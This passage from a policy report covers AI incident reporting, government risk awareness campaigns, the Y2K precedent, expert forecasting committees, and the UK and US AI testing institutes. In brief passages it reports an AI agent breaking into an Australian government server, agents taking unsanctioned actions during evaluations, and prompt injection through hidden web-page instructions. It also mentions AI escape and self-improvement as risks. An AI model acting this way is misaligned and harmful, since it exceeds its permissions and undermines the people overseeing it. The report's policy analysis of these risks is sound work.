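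Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets, since a full report may describe an unreleased model. Details of how an agent broke into a system could also help other attackers until the owner fixes the vulnerability. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The EU AI Act lets authorities share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements, so governments would need to sign them before an emergency.

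A company can often send an urgent warning without revealing confidential details. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the server would carry out instructions sent without a password through its public reporting interface, and listed what the model had read and created. That was enough for the agency to start repairs without knowing how OpenAI had trained the model. A regulator with access to the developer would still need the confidential details to judge whether the same model was likely to break in elsewhere.

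## How governments run risk awareness campaigns and whether they work

Even a prompt warning doesn't help people who don't know how to respond to it. A risk awareness campaign is an organised government effort to help specific audiences understand the AI risks they face and prepare for them.

Most AI literacy programmes aim instead to teach people to use AI. A nurse on such a course might learn to write clear instructions for a chatbot and check its answers, but she could still give her password to a caller who has cloned her manager's voice. People who never use AI can also become victims, so the number of people who complete a course is a poor measure of how well a country would cope with an attack.

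What people need to know depends on their job. Ministry officials should know which public services an AI-assisted attack could stop and who would take charge. Bank and energy regulators need to recognise an AI incident when a firm describes one. Legislators need to know enough to judge a bill and question a company's evidence. Operators of power, water and telephone networks must be able to repair software quickly and keep running without it. Hospitals must be able to do the same while still treating patients. Schools need to know how to protect pupils' records and respond to fake sexual images of pupils. Most of the public needs to know how to recognise fraud and where to verify an official announcement.

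### The EU's literacy duty

The EU AI Act's definition of AI literacy, in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, includes both the skills to use AI in an informed way and awareness of its risks and possible harm. Article 4 has required organisations to act on AI literacy since February 2025. The original text, which the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, required those that develop or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the staff who work with those systems.

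In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this duty and having governments encourage literacy instead. Parliament refused, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member governments, also wanted a voluntary approach, but the final text did not adopt one, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (*Digital omnibus on AI*, 2026). Since July 2026, organisations have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among these staff, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

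The duty is still binding, but the new wording makes it easier for employers to meet. An inspector could previously ask whether a hospital's radiologists knew enough to use their diagnostic software safely. Now the hospital could probably satisfy the inspector by showing that it had offered them a suitable course.

Article 4 also leaves out many of the people a risk campaign has to reach, because it covers only those who operate or use AI systems for an organisation. For example, it does not cover a switchboard operator at a hospital that doesn't use AI, even if she gets calls from cloned voices. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a version that would have had the Commission and governments support AI literacy in the wider population. The final article requires them to support only the organisations that have the duty. A recital in the Act, reproduced by the documentation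 site Springlex, mentions promoting public awareness of AI's risks and benefits, but recitals create no duties.

The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. *Helping citizens understand AI*, from data.europa.eu, describes an online collection of literacy practices that already lets organisations learn from each other. Such a collection would be more useful if it showed which practices change what staff do.

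### A campaign in a hospital network

Suppose a health ministry is planning a campaign to warn a network of twelve hospitals that criminals are using AI to find weaknesses in hospital software and to imitate the voices of staff. The second threat builds on an existing fraud. In April 2024 the US health department's cyber centre warned that criminals were phoning hospital help desks, posing as finance employees with broken phones and asking the help desk to let a new device log in. They then redirected payments to their own accounts. The centre said such callers might also use AI to imitate voices.

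The ministry starts by measuring what people know and do. It sends managers a questionnaire, but people who answer correctly may act differently when an angry surgeon calls. So testers also make 120 calls to help desks, with the hospitals' permission, pretending to be doctors who have lost their phones. Staff reset the password in 72 of the calls (60 percent). Inspectors also find that the hospitals typically take three weeks to install an urgent software patch.

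Next the ministry chooses the risks its audience can act on. A hospital can't stop a developer from losing control of a model, so that subject belongs in briefings for ministers and regulators. The hospital campaign covers only software intrusion and voice fraud.

The ministry then needs messengers whom staff will trust. It chooses a doctor who worked through a cyberattack at another hospital and, for the technical teams, an engineer from the national cyber agency. It doesn't use a security software company, which would have an obvious interest in frightening staff, or a minister, who might seem to be defending the government's record.

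Each group gets one action:

| Audience | What the campaign asks them to do |
|---|---|
| Hospital boards | Approve in advance the loss of patient records for a few hours during urgent repairs |
| Technical teams | Repair systems that attackers can reach from the internet within three days |
| Help desks | Hang up and call the person back on the number in the staff directory |
| Finance offices | Have a second person confirm any change to a supplier's bank details |
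| Ward staff | Report odd calls and logins to one internal number |
| Patients | Ring the hospital's published number if a caller asks for money |

Help desks are told to call people back on the number in the directory because listeners are bad at judging whether a voice is real. Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, played real and artificial speech to 529 people, who recognised the artificial clips 73 percent of the time. Listening to examples beforehand improved their results only slightly. Calling back works even if the imitation is perfect, provided the directory is correct and the criminal doesn't control the phone.

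The ministry then runs a rehearsal in which organisers tell a hospital to act as if its patient records have disappeared. An actor using a clone of the finance director's voice also demands an emergency payment. Observers time how long the wards take to switch to paper and note who calls the cyber agency. They may find, for example, that the hospital stores the agency's number in the system that has supposedly failed.

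Finally, the ministry measures again. It drew lots to decide which six hospitals would get the campaign immediately and which six would get it three months later, so it can compare the two groups before the second group's campaign starts.

| | Password resets in 60 test calls before | Password resets in 60 test calls after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Six hospitals with the campaign | 36 (60%) | 15 (25%) |
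| Six hospitals still waiting | 36 (60%) | 30 (50%) |

Without the second group, the ministry would credit the campaign with the whole drop of 35 percentage points. But the rate also fell by 10 points in hospitals without the campaign, perhaps because staff had read about fraud in the news or had begun to recognise the testers. A better estimate of the campaign's effect is therefore 25 points, though this is still uncertain because each group had only six hospitals. The ministry should repeat the calls a year later, since staff forget instructions and new employees arrive.

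### Warnings from cyber agencies and supervisors

Cyber agencies have produced some of the most direct official warnings about frontier AI. On 15 April 2026, days after Anthropic previewed its Mythos model, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency warned firms that such models could cut the time needed to find weaknesses and develop attacks from months to hours. It told firms to fix weaknesses in internet-connected systems, require a second proof of identity at login and remove access that staff no longer needed, as reported in CNA's *Singapore urges firms to strengthen cybersecurity amid AI risks after Anthropic’s Mythos preview*. The agency also said it had seen no sign of anyone misusing these capabilities, which helps prevent needless alarm by showing firms that the measures are precautions.

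The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning on 22 June. They expected frontier models to transform cyber attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They wanted company boards to take responsibility for the problem and called for a "whole-of-society response", according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered cyber threats are months away, not years*. But Satter (2026), in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*, found that the three-page statement had little detail and mostly repeated standard security advice.

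People may stop reading warnings that repeat standard advice, even if the advice is right. In March and April 2017, the English health service's digital agency sent hospitals critical alerts telling them to install a Windows patch. In May, the WannaCry attack exploited the flaw that the patch fixed and disrupted about a third of England's 236 hospital trusts. Britain's National Audit Office later found that the health department had no formal way of checking whether hospitals had followed its advice. The department had a plan for responding to a cyberattack but had not tested it locally. Phoning each hospital that had not confirmed installing the patch would probably have achieved more than sending more alerts.

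In their statement, the Five Eyes agencies urged organisations to use AI to find their own weaknesses and respond faster, as Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* reported. This may be good advice, but it also helps companies that sell AI, including those whose models prompted the warning. Governments can address suspicions of commercial influence by relying on their own tests instead of company claims. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested Mythos and found it more capable of complex cyberattacks than other AI tools. Agencies can also recommend free precautions before products that organisations would have to buy.

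An agency with the authority to give orders can do more than warn. Around the time of the joint statement, the US cyber agency CISA cut the deadline for government officials to fix serious weaknesses in their networks to three days, citing AI threats. The order did not cover most essential services. A CIA official said at a conference that private organisations operate 80 percent of America's critical infrastructure (Jamison, 2026, *CIA, Industry Officials Warn Advanced AI Models Reshaping Federal Cybersecurity*). For these organisations, the government has to rely on persuasion or on the powers of other regulators.

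Financial supervisors have an advantage in raising awareness because banks already read their notices and expect them to follow up. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit listed signs that a customer might be using deepfakes, such as identity photos that don't match other documents. It asked banks to include a set phrase in suspicious activity reports so that officials could find the deepfake cases. After Anthropic previewed Mythos, the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority discussed weaknesses in important computer systems with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the Financial Times.

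### Briefings, exercises and public programmes

In late 2023, leaders of the US Senate held nine private forums on AI with more than 150 participants from companies, universities, unions and campaign groups. One forum dealt with catastrophic scenarios. Three years later Congress had not passed a frontier safety law, so the forums informed senators but did not lead them to agree. The participants included heads of the companies that such a law would regulate. Parliaments that want independent advice can get it from their own research services or from expert committees.

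Exercises on AI emergencies are still rare. In June 2024, CISA held what it called the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI security, in which more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies talked through an imaginary incident and decided what they would do. A second exercise followed that autumn. CISA used the lessons in a voluntary guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and the government should share information about attacks on AI systems. The exercises mainly involved specialists, so they did not test whether an ordinary hospital or town council would know what to do.

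Elsewhere, governments have mostly added AI risks to courses, security notices and election campaigns. In November 2025, India launched YUVA AI for All, a free course of four and a half hours with a target of 10 million people. It covers safe and responsible use, but most of it explains what AI is and what people can do with it. In December 2025, Nigeria's information technology agency warned the public about weaknesses in ChatGPT that could let hidden instructions on web pages extract private data. Brazil's electoral court came closest to the rule of one action per audience when it set up a free phone line, 1491, before the 2024 local elections so that voters could report false content, including deepfakes.

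These programmes are easier to compare by their aims than by their results, because governments have published little on whether people behaved more safely afterwards. Neither a target of 10 million people nor the number who complete a course shows this. Nearly 40 percent of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment had stable arrangements for public participation, risk communication and literacy, but a country can have these without telling its institutions about the most severe risks.

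No government appears to have run a campaign on catastrophic AI risk across its institutions. The 2026 warnings about cyberattacks came close, but they did not cover biological weapons or loss of control. One reason may be that many institutions could do little with such a warning. A primary school, for example, can take no useful precaution against an AI system that escapes its developer. But companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying dangerous sequences, data centre operators can practise cutting off a runaway agent, and electricity companies can rehearse running the grid by hand. A campaign on catastrophic risk could start with a few hundred such organisations instead of the whole population.

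### Whether warnings change minds and behaviour

Many people are already worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of adults in 25 countries, a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 16 percent were more excited than concerned. In the United States, half were more concerned. Familiarity varied even more. Fewer than 15 percent of people in India and Kenya had heard or read a lot about AI. A campaign there would have to start by explaining the basics, while one in the United States could go straight to what people should do.

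There is less evidence about officials. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Many felt unprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Such self-reports are a reason to offer briefings, but a government would have to test officials to learn which facts they lack.

Some critics fear that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this by showing 10,800 people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This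 is good evidence about opinion shortly after reading a headline, but it doesn't show which risks a ministry would address if it had money for only one campaign.

Another concern is that frightening messages make people panic or give up. *Appealing to fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with about 27,000 participants, mostly from health research. Frightening messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, at 0.29 standard deviations, and the researchers found no conditions in which they backfired. Messages worked better when they told people what they could do, and when the action was needed only once. This supports giving each audience one clear action, but it is less encouraging for software repairs, which hospitals have to keep making.

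Campaigns usually change behaviour less than their organisers hope. Snyder and Hamilton (2002) combined results from 48 American health campaigns. On average, the campaigns raised the share of people who adopted the recommended behaviour by roughly 9 percentage points. The increase was about 17 points when the campaign included enforcement, such as police checks on seat belts, and about 5 when it didn't. Health campaigns repeat simple advice on familiar risks, so a government should probably not expect larger effects from public messages about AI. Campaigns aimed at regulated institutions may work better, because inspectors can enforce the advice.

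The evidence closest to the hospital example comes from the University of California San Diego's health system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to different kinds of training or to none, and sent them ten rounds of simulated phishing emails over eight months. Trained staff fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. The content of the email mattered far more, as fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a request to update a password, but about 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to holiday rules.

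Many staff in that study spent little time on the training page, so a rehearsed phone procedure might do better. Even so, a hospital shouldn't depend on every employee being alert. It could configure its software so that nobody can reset a password until a colleague has logged the return call. The campaign would then have the easier task of explaining why the extra step exists and stopping staff from looking for ways around it.

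### Preparing for the year 2000

The largest precedent for a campaign about a technological risk is the effort to prevent computer failures on 1 January 2000. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they could read 2000 as 1900. In 1996 a computer rejected a batch of tinned corned beef because it calculated that the tins were 96 years out of date. Nobody knew how many power stations, banks and hospitals had similar faults. In 1998 the OECD warned that, although awareness was increasing, many countries had only recently begun to act on a large scale. It was particularly worried about health care, small businesses and parts of government.

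The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) documents Britain's campaign on the millennium bug in unusual detail. In September 1997, ministers set up a company called Action 2000, expecting business owners to trust experienced business people more than politicians. The government funded the company, which gave free advice, unlike consultants who were selling repairs. It concentrated on 250,000 firms with 10 to 249 employees, which produced about 30 percent of national income. By March 1998, a quarter of businesses had reportedly not started work on the bug.

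Action 2000 combined national advertising with a telephone line, local advisers and notes that banks enclosed with customers' statements. It also persuaded large companies to help their smaller suppliers. Many lawyers had told firms to say nothing about their readiness, so Action 2000 devised a pledge that let firms exchange information with less fear of being sued. When it found that hotels and caterers in south-west England were behind, it appointed a regional manager to work with local trade groups.

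For essential services, the campaign relied on inspection and publicity. Independent assessors examined 25 sectors and gave each a colour. Blue meant they had found no risk of serious disruption. The whole water sector was amber in October 1998 and blue by June 1999. Assessors also reported on individual organisations, and Action 2000 warned that it would publicly name any that fell behind. All 25 sectors were blue by the end of November 1999.

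The government also feared causing panic, because people hoarding food or emptying their bank accounts could do more damage than the fault itself. It released information steadily throughout 1999, admitted that some things might go wrong, and sent a booklet to homes in November. By contrast, the international civil aviation body didn't open its website on the readiness of airports and airlines until December, and stories about aircraft falling from the sky continued in the meantime.

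The government reported that 86 percent of small and medium-sized firms were ready in time. This is a good result, but the figure comes from the campaign's organizers, and there was no comparison group. Some firms would have acted anyway because large customers were pressing their suppliers to make repairs.

### The International Y2K Cooperation Center

Countries also depended on each other's banks, airports and telephone networks. In December 1998, representatives of more than 120 countries met at the United Nations and asked for a small body to coordinate work on the year 2000 problem, commonly called Y2K. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened two months later under UN auspices, with World Bank funding.

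The centre worked through national coordinators, whom more than 170 governments had named to lead their preparations. It couldn't order any country to make repairs. According to the final report of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), it emailed the coordinators a bulletin about every ten days, supported 45 regional conferences and published information on each country's progress. Developed countries gave more than $100 million in direct aid to poorer ones, and the World Bank lent another $169 million. Britain gave £10 million to a World Bank programme, the first and largest contribution from any country.

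The network stayed in contact as the date changed. *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records a call on 4 January between coordinators from countries including Japan, South Korea, Morocco, Chile and Mexico. By then 142 countries had sent reports. One of the few failures was a temperature gauge at a Venezuelan aluminium plant, which the workers then ran by hand. The centre had received reports from 159 countries by the time it closed in March 2000.

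The centre depended on what governments chose to tell it. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Brazil, had reported no incidents on the centre's website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. An AI network that depended on national coordinators would have the same weakness.

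### Whether the effort was needed

So little went wrong that people soon asked whether the work had been necessary. The Senate committee estimated that the United States had spent $100 billion and judged the expense justified. The economist John Quiggin (2004) disagreed, arguing in *The Y2K scare* that governments and companies had wasted most of the money and should have repaired most systems only when they failed.

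Italy was Quiggin's main example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its repairs covered only critical systems, yet the country had no serious failures. Small firms that did little also had few problems. Quiggin thought the signs of exaggeration were visible beforehand. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, but no critical system was reported to have failed that year. The Senate committee's figures partly support him, since estimates of the failure rate for chips built into equipment fell from 2 or 3 percent to 0.001 percent by late 1999.

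Defenders replied that countries that started late had benefited from the work of others. In an interview republished by the Co-Intelligence Institute, John Koskinen, who coordinated the US effort, said that developing countries relied less on computers and had learned from other countries. The cooperation centre added that automated tools had cut the cost of repairs from one or two dollars per line of code in 1996 to a few cents. Thomas (2017), who audited the preparations of Britain's air traffic service, also credited the repairs with preventing much worse consequences. He had led Deloitte's international Y2K services, so he knew the systems well but also had a professional stake in that conclusion.

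Quiggin asked why Australia should not have waited as Italy did, if waiting was so cheap. But someone had to find the faults and develop the tools before others could use them, and a country that ran the world's payment systems could hardly go last. Most likely, critical systems needed the work, but many organisations also checked far too many other systems. Nobody has established how much of the money was wasted. Quiggin later wrote in *Y2K* that almost no serious peer-reviewed research had examined the size of the problem or compared the possible responses.

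The dispute is much more about repairs than campaigns. Australia's federal government budgeted A$530 million for Y2K work on its own systems and only A$14 million for encouraging everyone else to prepare. But a campaign can still cause waste by leading people to overspend. Quiggin explained that a manager who advised waiting would take the blame for any failure, whereas a manager who overspent could always claim to have prevented one. Gartner, which did much to spread concern about Y2K, also sold advice on how to deal with it.

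The same incentives exist for AI. A security company gains when its customers are frightened, and an official who has issued a warning can claim credit if nothing happens. Quiggin recommended formally assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view, and also recommended evaluating such programmes after they end. To apply this to AI, a government could publish its expected results before a campaign begins and pay an independent body to check them afterwards. It could also limit the campaign to precautions worth taking even if the forecasts are wrong. For example, a hospital that repairs its software and checks callers' identities also protects itself against criminals who don't use AI.

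Much of the method would transfer to AI, including national coordinators, independent messengers, public ratings and help for smaller organisations, but the problem is harder. Programmers knew what the date fault was, when it would occur and how to remove it permanently. Attackers with AI choose when to attack and change their methods when defences improve, so a campaign can't end on a set day. Waiting for a failure is also a worse strategy against an attacker than against a date fault, because the damage can be impossible to undo. A bus company can correct a misprinted ticket in an afternoon, but a hospital can't restore the privacy of patients whose records a criminal has copied.

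## How national expert committees anticipate AI risk

Risk anticipation means identifying and estimating harms before they occur, early enough to act on them. A health ministry, for example, can't warn hospitals about an attack that nobody in government has foreseen. Governments leave much of this anticipation to expert committees, standing groups that assess AI risks and advise on them. Britain set up its AI safety institute in 2023 with a similar mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

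How early a committee can warn of a danger depends largely on the information it has access to. An engineer testing an unreleased model may find a dangerous ability weeks before professors who learn of it, like everyone else, from published papers.

### Four kinds of expert body

| Kind of body | Example | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Published research and whatever agencies and companies share | Write reports for the president |
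| Parliamentary committee | Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Evidence from witnesses, mostly in public | Question ministers and companies, and publish recommendations |
| AI safety institute | Canada's Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute | Models that developers agree to provide | Test models and advise the government |
| Risk register unit | The Netherlands' Analysts Network for National Security | Information on every kind of national emergency | Rank AI risks against other risks |

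President Trump has commissioned his advisory council to report on AI risks, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A council can draw on people who wouldn't take a full-time government job, but it usually has few staff and no right to see a company's data.

A parliamentary committee can make executives and ministers answer questions in public. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that developers told the British committee they would not release unsafe models. Other evidence showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. The MPs could compare these accounts, but they couldn't test a model to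 check them.

Canada's government promised in 2026 to expand its institute. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that one body there runs academic research programmes and another does government-directed research. The expert also said that the national research council had recently been recruiting people to work on evaluating frontier models.

In the Netherlands, a network of research institutes prepares a risk analysis for the whole government. Its experts score scenarios such as floods, pandemics and cyberattacks on their likelihood and their impact on six national interests, including physical safety, the economy and political stability. Such a network may know little about AI models, but it can help ministers decide whether to spend more on countering AI-assisted attacks than on flood defences.

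### From early signs to an estimate

Suppose a committee wants to know whether an AI agent could shut down the country's hospital payment system within the next year. Its staff could begin by deciding which early signs matter, such as a model finding unknown flaws in common software, and then look for them in incident databases, test results and criminal forums. One such sign appeared on 22 October 2026, when governments and companies took websites offline because AI models had uncovered critical flaws in the programming language PHP, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. A committee that meets four times a year needs staff who can raise an alarm between meetings.

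Scanning for risks works badly when they give little warning. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement might appear only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

Scenarios help officials plan how they would respond to an event. In 2023 Britain's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which AI disappoints. For the payment system, a committee might imagine a criminal attack and an accidental break-in by a developer's own agent, like the Medicare breach in Australia. While working through the accident, officials might realise they have no emergency number for the developer. But a vivid scenario can seem more probable than it is, so it shouldn't replace an estimate of likelihood.

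Model testing gives more direct evidence. Engineers can build a copy of the payment system on an isolated network, tell a model to attack it and record how far it gets. Repeating the test with each new model shows a trend. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete in the AI Security Institute's tests had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend.

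A test can mislead if engineers look only at its final result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that checking whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. Testing can also cause harm. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten of its own evaluation runs.

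A committee can compare an AI risk with other risks by scoring its likelihood and impact. Britain's National Risk Register scores each risk from 1 to 5 on both, based on a reasonable worst case. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2 percent, and a 5 means above 25 percent. Scoring suits a single event, such as an attack on a payment system. AI as a whole is not a single event, so the British government treats it mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and analyses it separately.

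The World Internet Conference's expert committee on AI sorted risks by how they unfold. It recommended rapid containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms and long-term monitoring for harms that build up slowly. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before deployment, against thresholds chosen in advance. This approach avoids made-up numbers for risks nobody can estimate, but finance ministers can't use it to decide how much to spend.

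If an event has never happened, there are no statistics on it, so the committee has to ask experts for their judgement in a structured way. It first writes a question that can be read only one way, such as whether an AI agent will stop the payment system for more than 24 hours before a given date. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The staff circulate the answers without names, the experts discuss why they differ, and everyone answers again. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior professor to sway the others. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed an early version of this procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Some later methods give more weight to experts who do well on practice questions with known answers.

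### Five experts and three averages

Suppose five experts' final estimates of the chance of the payment failure within a year are 1, 2, 5, 10 and 40 percent. The mean is 11.6 percent, and the median, the middle estimate, is 5 percent.

A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 10 percent chance gives odds of 10/90, or about 0.111. The odds from the five estimates are about 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.111 and 0.667. Multiplying them together and taking the fifth root gives mean odds of about 0.0604. Dividing 0.0604 by 1.0604 gives a probability of about 5.7 percent.

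The methods react differently to the highest estimate:

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five estimates | 11.6% | 5% | 5.7% |
| Highest estimate is 80% instead of 40% | 19.6% | 5% | 8.0% |
| Highest estimate left out | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The choice of method can change a government's decision. Suppose a backup system costs €8 million and would prevent a loss of €100 million. If the probability of that loss is 11.6 percent, the expected loss is €11.6 million and the backup is worth buying. If the probability is 5 or 5.7 percent, the backup isn't worth buying because the expected loss is less than €8 million.

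No method is always right. The mean makes sense if the committee thinks each expert is equally likely to have the correct probability. The median protects against one careless or extreme answer, but it would stay at 5 percent even if the most worried expert became almost certain. The geometric mean of odds uses every answer but gives less influence to one high number among several low ones.

Before combining the five estimates, the committee should ask why one expert said 40 percent. If she has seen a developer's confidential test results, the others need to see those results, or at least a summary, before they estimate again. If she is just more pessimistic about AI, her estimate is no better informed than theirs. The committee should then report all five estimates, the method it used to combine them and the main reason for the disagreement. A minister who sees only the combined estimate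 of 6 percent would not know that one expert said 40 percent.

### How well experts have predicted AI progress

Experts have often underestimated how quickly models would improve on difficult tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) to forecast AI results, then compared their forecasts with the outcomes in 2025. The specialists had given AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 percent, and the superforecasters about 10 percent.

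Other forecasts were too high. In a 2025 trial by the testing organisation METR, economists and AI specialists expected AI tools to cut the time experienced programmers needed for their tasks by nearly 40 percent, but the programmers took 19 percent longer with the tools of early 2025. Early in 2026, the *AI 2027* scenario's forecasters checked their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been only about 65 percent as fast as they expected.

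Estimates of current trends also go out of date quickly. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 it had shortened that estimate to five months, which raised the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to more than fivefold. A committee planning defences for the following year would have needed to revise its plan within six months.

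These results don't measure how well experts predict disasters. A model can pass a hacking test long before a criminal uses it against a hospital, and serious AI disasters are too rare to test many forecasts. The results still justify forecasting in wide ranges and updating often. A committee should also record its forecasts with dates and publish how they turned out, so that ministers can see whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate risk.

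### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart do similar work with very different resources. The US body, part of the Commerce Department, was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| | AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
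|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £66 million, or almost $90 million | $10 million or $15 million, depending on the account |
| Law defining its role | None | None, but a bill is in Congress |
| Access to models before release | Voluntary, and sometimes later than the Americans | Voluntary, often before foreign testers |
| Publishes test results | Yes | Stopped in June 2026 |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

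In October 2026, Lee and Hedlin put the British institute's budget at almost $90 million and CAISSI's at $15 million. Mint's *AI oversight* gives a similar figure for Britain, but the Associated Press and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* put CAISSI's funding at $10 million. FedScoop's figure is for the 2026 fiscal year and matches the two previous years. The accounts don't explain the difference, so the safest estimate is that Britain spends roughly six to nine times as much as the United States on its institute.

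Both budgets may grow. The British government announced another £120 million for its institute on 24 October, according to AFP. A US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would define CAISSI's role in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought CAISSI would need closer to $100 million.

The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Budget may not be the only reason for this difference, since CAISI can test models in classified settings and companies might leave those findings out of public documents.

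The type of access matters as much as the number of testers. A tester with black-box access can only send requests and read the answers, as a customer would, while one with white-box access can also examine the model's internal workings. A tester who sees only the finished product may be unable to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to use it. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and that developers often gave it models with reduced or no safeguards.

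British access is less secure because the main developers are American. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the AI Security Institute before the model's release on 1 September 2026 while giving US organisations access, and that some British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision at the time. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

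Three weeks later, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold further models from foreign testers until US authorities had reviewed them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a senior US official who described this as the policy for every new frontier model. But the policy did not always keep the British institute out, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release earlier that month.

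In October Narayan said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that he also said a country that relies on another's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A legal right of access would strengthen Britain's position with the companies, but it could not override an American order. If the US government told a company to keep a model away from British testers, the company could obey both countries' laws only by not offering the model in Britain.

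### Who controls the experts

Ministers can easily redirect an expert institute that isn't set up by law. In a February 2025 speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute and said it would focus on security and crime. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. This made the institute's role clearer, but another minister could change it again. A law could set the institute's tasks, protect its director and guarantee its right to publish, although parliament could still cut its budget.

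The White House has intervened more directly in CAISI. In April 2026 it removed the centre's chosen director, Collin Burns, after four days, and in June it stopped the centre from publishing test reports. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that political pressure could mute the centre's findings. Others thought closer contact with the president might bring it more influence and money.

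The centre would benefit from more influence. It tested Anthropic's models days before the government took them offline in June, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. That gives the institute direct access to the person who makes decisions, but may make it harder to criticise him.

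Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Barring them all would leave a committee short of expertise. A government can instead require members to declare their past employers, sell relevant shares and sit out discussions of their former companies. Advisory councils need such rules too. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly Trump's AI adviser, now serves on the president's technology advisory council, presumably the one preparing the risk report.

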